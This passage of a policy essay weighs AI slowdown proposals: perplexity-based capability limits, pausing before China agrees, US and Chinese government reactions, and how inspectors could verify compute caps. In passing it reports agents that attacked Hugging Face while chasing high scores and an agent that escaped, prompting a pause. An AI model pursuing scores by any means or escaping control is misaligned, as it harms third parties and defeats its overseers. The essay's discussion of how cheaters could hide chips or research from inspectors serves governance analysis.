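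If the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by only a few days, it probably reduces Anthropic's technical lead only slightly. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a company can sustain the much longer slowdown that Amodei's "extra year or two" would require.

### Limits based on perplexity

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

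They wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. If p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely choices. A better model has a lower perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, so it is natural to compare models by how well they predict. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures even though they help competitors see where it stands.

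Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss, and therefore perplexity, as the basis for a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning.
- Companies could easily game it. For example, a company could hold back useful data from pretraining and add it afterwards.
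- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. This could make AI less safe if models learned to pursue high scores by any means, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If a perplexity limit had the same effect on the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov isn't sure that it would, particularly if companies shifted their effort to whatever the limit didn't cover.

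Comparing companies is also difficult. Mowshowitz points out that they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 2 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Measuring the loss per character would solve the first problem, but inspectors would still have to find test passages that neither company had trained on.

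An advantage of limiting perplexity instead of compute is that perplexity falls when a company finds a way to train a better model with the same amount of compute. Tenobrus, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks perplexity is the better measure for this reason. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to use it alone. A limit that combined it with tests of finished models would be harder to evade.

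OpenAI's proposal is also incomplete. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They said they wanted other companies to join because OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost".

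### Whether to pause before China agrees

Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In his November essay he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits, because he thinks companies can build it safely, and because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A week later he was willing to support a pause only if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

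Lifland and his colleagues would reverse the order. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, and would also try to slow China down.

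Amodei wants an extra year or two, and Lifland expects safety to take many years. The American lead is too short for either, so Amodei needs China to slow down too, or chip restrictions to hold it back, almost as much as Lifland does.

An early pause could also use up the lead before negotiators had agreed on anything. The talks on the Baruch Plan went on for three years and failed. But a pause may shrink the lead by less than its own length. Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from during a pause. The United States also has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it could quickly regain any lead it lost. A pause of a few weeks would therefore be much less risky than one with no end date, though it would give negotiators very little time.

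Amodei gives a similar answer to people who worry about China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei claims that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees with this part but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", and that by racing to set an example the company encourages others to race.

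### The American government's position

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also described the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that companies could regulate themselves.

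The objection that a slowdown would help China is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weak against an agreement that also binds China, or against the July request for tools to verify such an agreement.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, gave a different answer, according to *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He said that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop and doesn't need anyone to force it. This is a fair test of sincerity for a company that thinks its own AI would be too dangerous even without rivals. But it doesn't help companies in a prisoner's dilemma, which need a rule that applies to all of them.

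The White House offered a voluntary agreement instead of a rule. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could make it easier to see what companies are doing. But the accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

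The US government has been more open to talking with China than to slowing down. Kratsios said the two countries could have productive discussions about avoiding shared risks. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

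### China's response

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering, while *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes Beijing's reply to the commerce ministry. Amodei had proposed coordination in the essay, but he had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

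*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse have the same aim, to contain China. The experts also called for more coordination between major economies. Neither they nor the ministries are known to have ruled out an agreement that treats both countries alike, though the experts' call is not an official offer to negotiate.

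Chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, because they help it keep its lead. But they also give China a reason to see any American offer to slow down together as a trap. If the controls lead China to build a separate chip industry, foreign inspectors will find it harder to count China's chips.

The two governments would also want different limits, and each could present the one that favoured it as the fair one. If each halved its computing power, the United States would still have seven times as much as China. If both accepted the same ceiling on the size of a training run, the United States would give up much of that advantage.

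### How inspectors could check a limit on compute

An agreement could limit compute because frontier training needs so many chips. The size of a training run is

compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed, they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A country that hid 1,000 such chips would need almost 25 years to do the same.

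Inspectors could check a ceiling in several steps:

1. Each country declares its chips and data centres. Inspectors compare the list with the records of chip factories and look for hidden sites, which use a lot of power and give off heat.
2. They check what the declared chips are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer. Limiting the connections between groups would therefore make a large training run much harder.
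3. The developer saves copies of a model during training. Inspectors repeat a short part of the run and see whether they get the same result.
4. Employees can report violations safely, in case the other checks fail.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than pretraining. During it, a model practises tasks and spends most of its time producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors might have to examine the answers themselves, and companies and governments would resist showing them. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside American companies could examine them, but China would have to let foreigners into its laboratories, which the Soviet Union refused to do in the 1940s.

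Inspectors also have to find cheating before the cheater gains much from it. With capability doubling every 4.5 months, a country that cheated for six months while its rival stood still would become about 2.5 times as capable as before. If an intelligence explosion had already made progress ten times faster, the same six months would make it about 10,000 times as capable. Lifland's case for pausing early is therefore stronger than the few days or weeks of delay suggest, because inspections that might be fast enough now might be too slow once progress accelerates.

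The largest gap is algorithmic progress. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, then after 30 months the 1,000 hidden chips could do in 90 days the training that now takes 100,000 chips the same time.

The agreement might slow this progress by limiting the chips available for experiments. The AI Futures Project favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI research over rules that block a model until its developer improves safety. How well the caps would work depends on how large experiments have to be, as does the intelligence explosion. If a few hundred chips are enough, research could continue almost unnoticed.

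Negotiators could keep lowering the ceiling, but to offset a doubling every 4.5 months they would have to cut it to about a sixth of its previous level each year. Within a few years it would cover clusters that many ordinary companies own, and inspectors would have far more sites to visit. A ban on the research itself would avoid this, but a few people working out an algorithm leave much less evidence than a data centre does.
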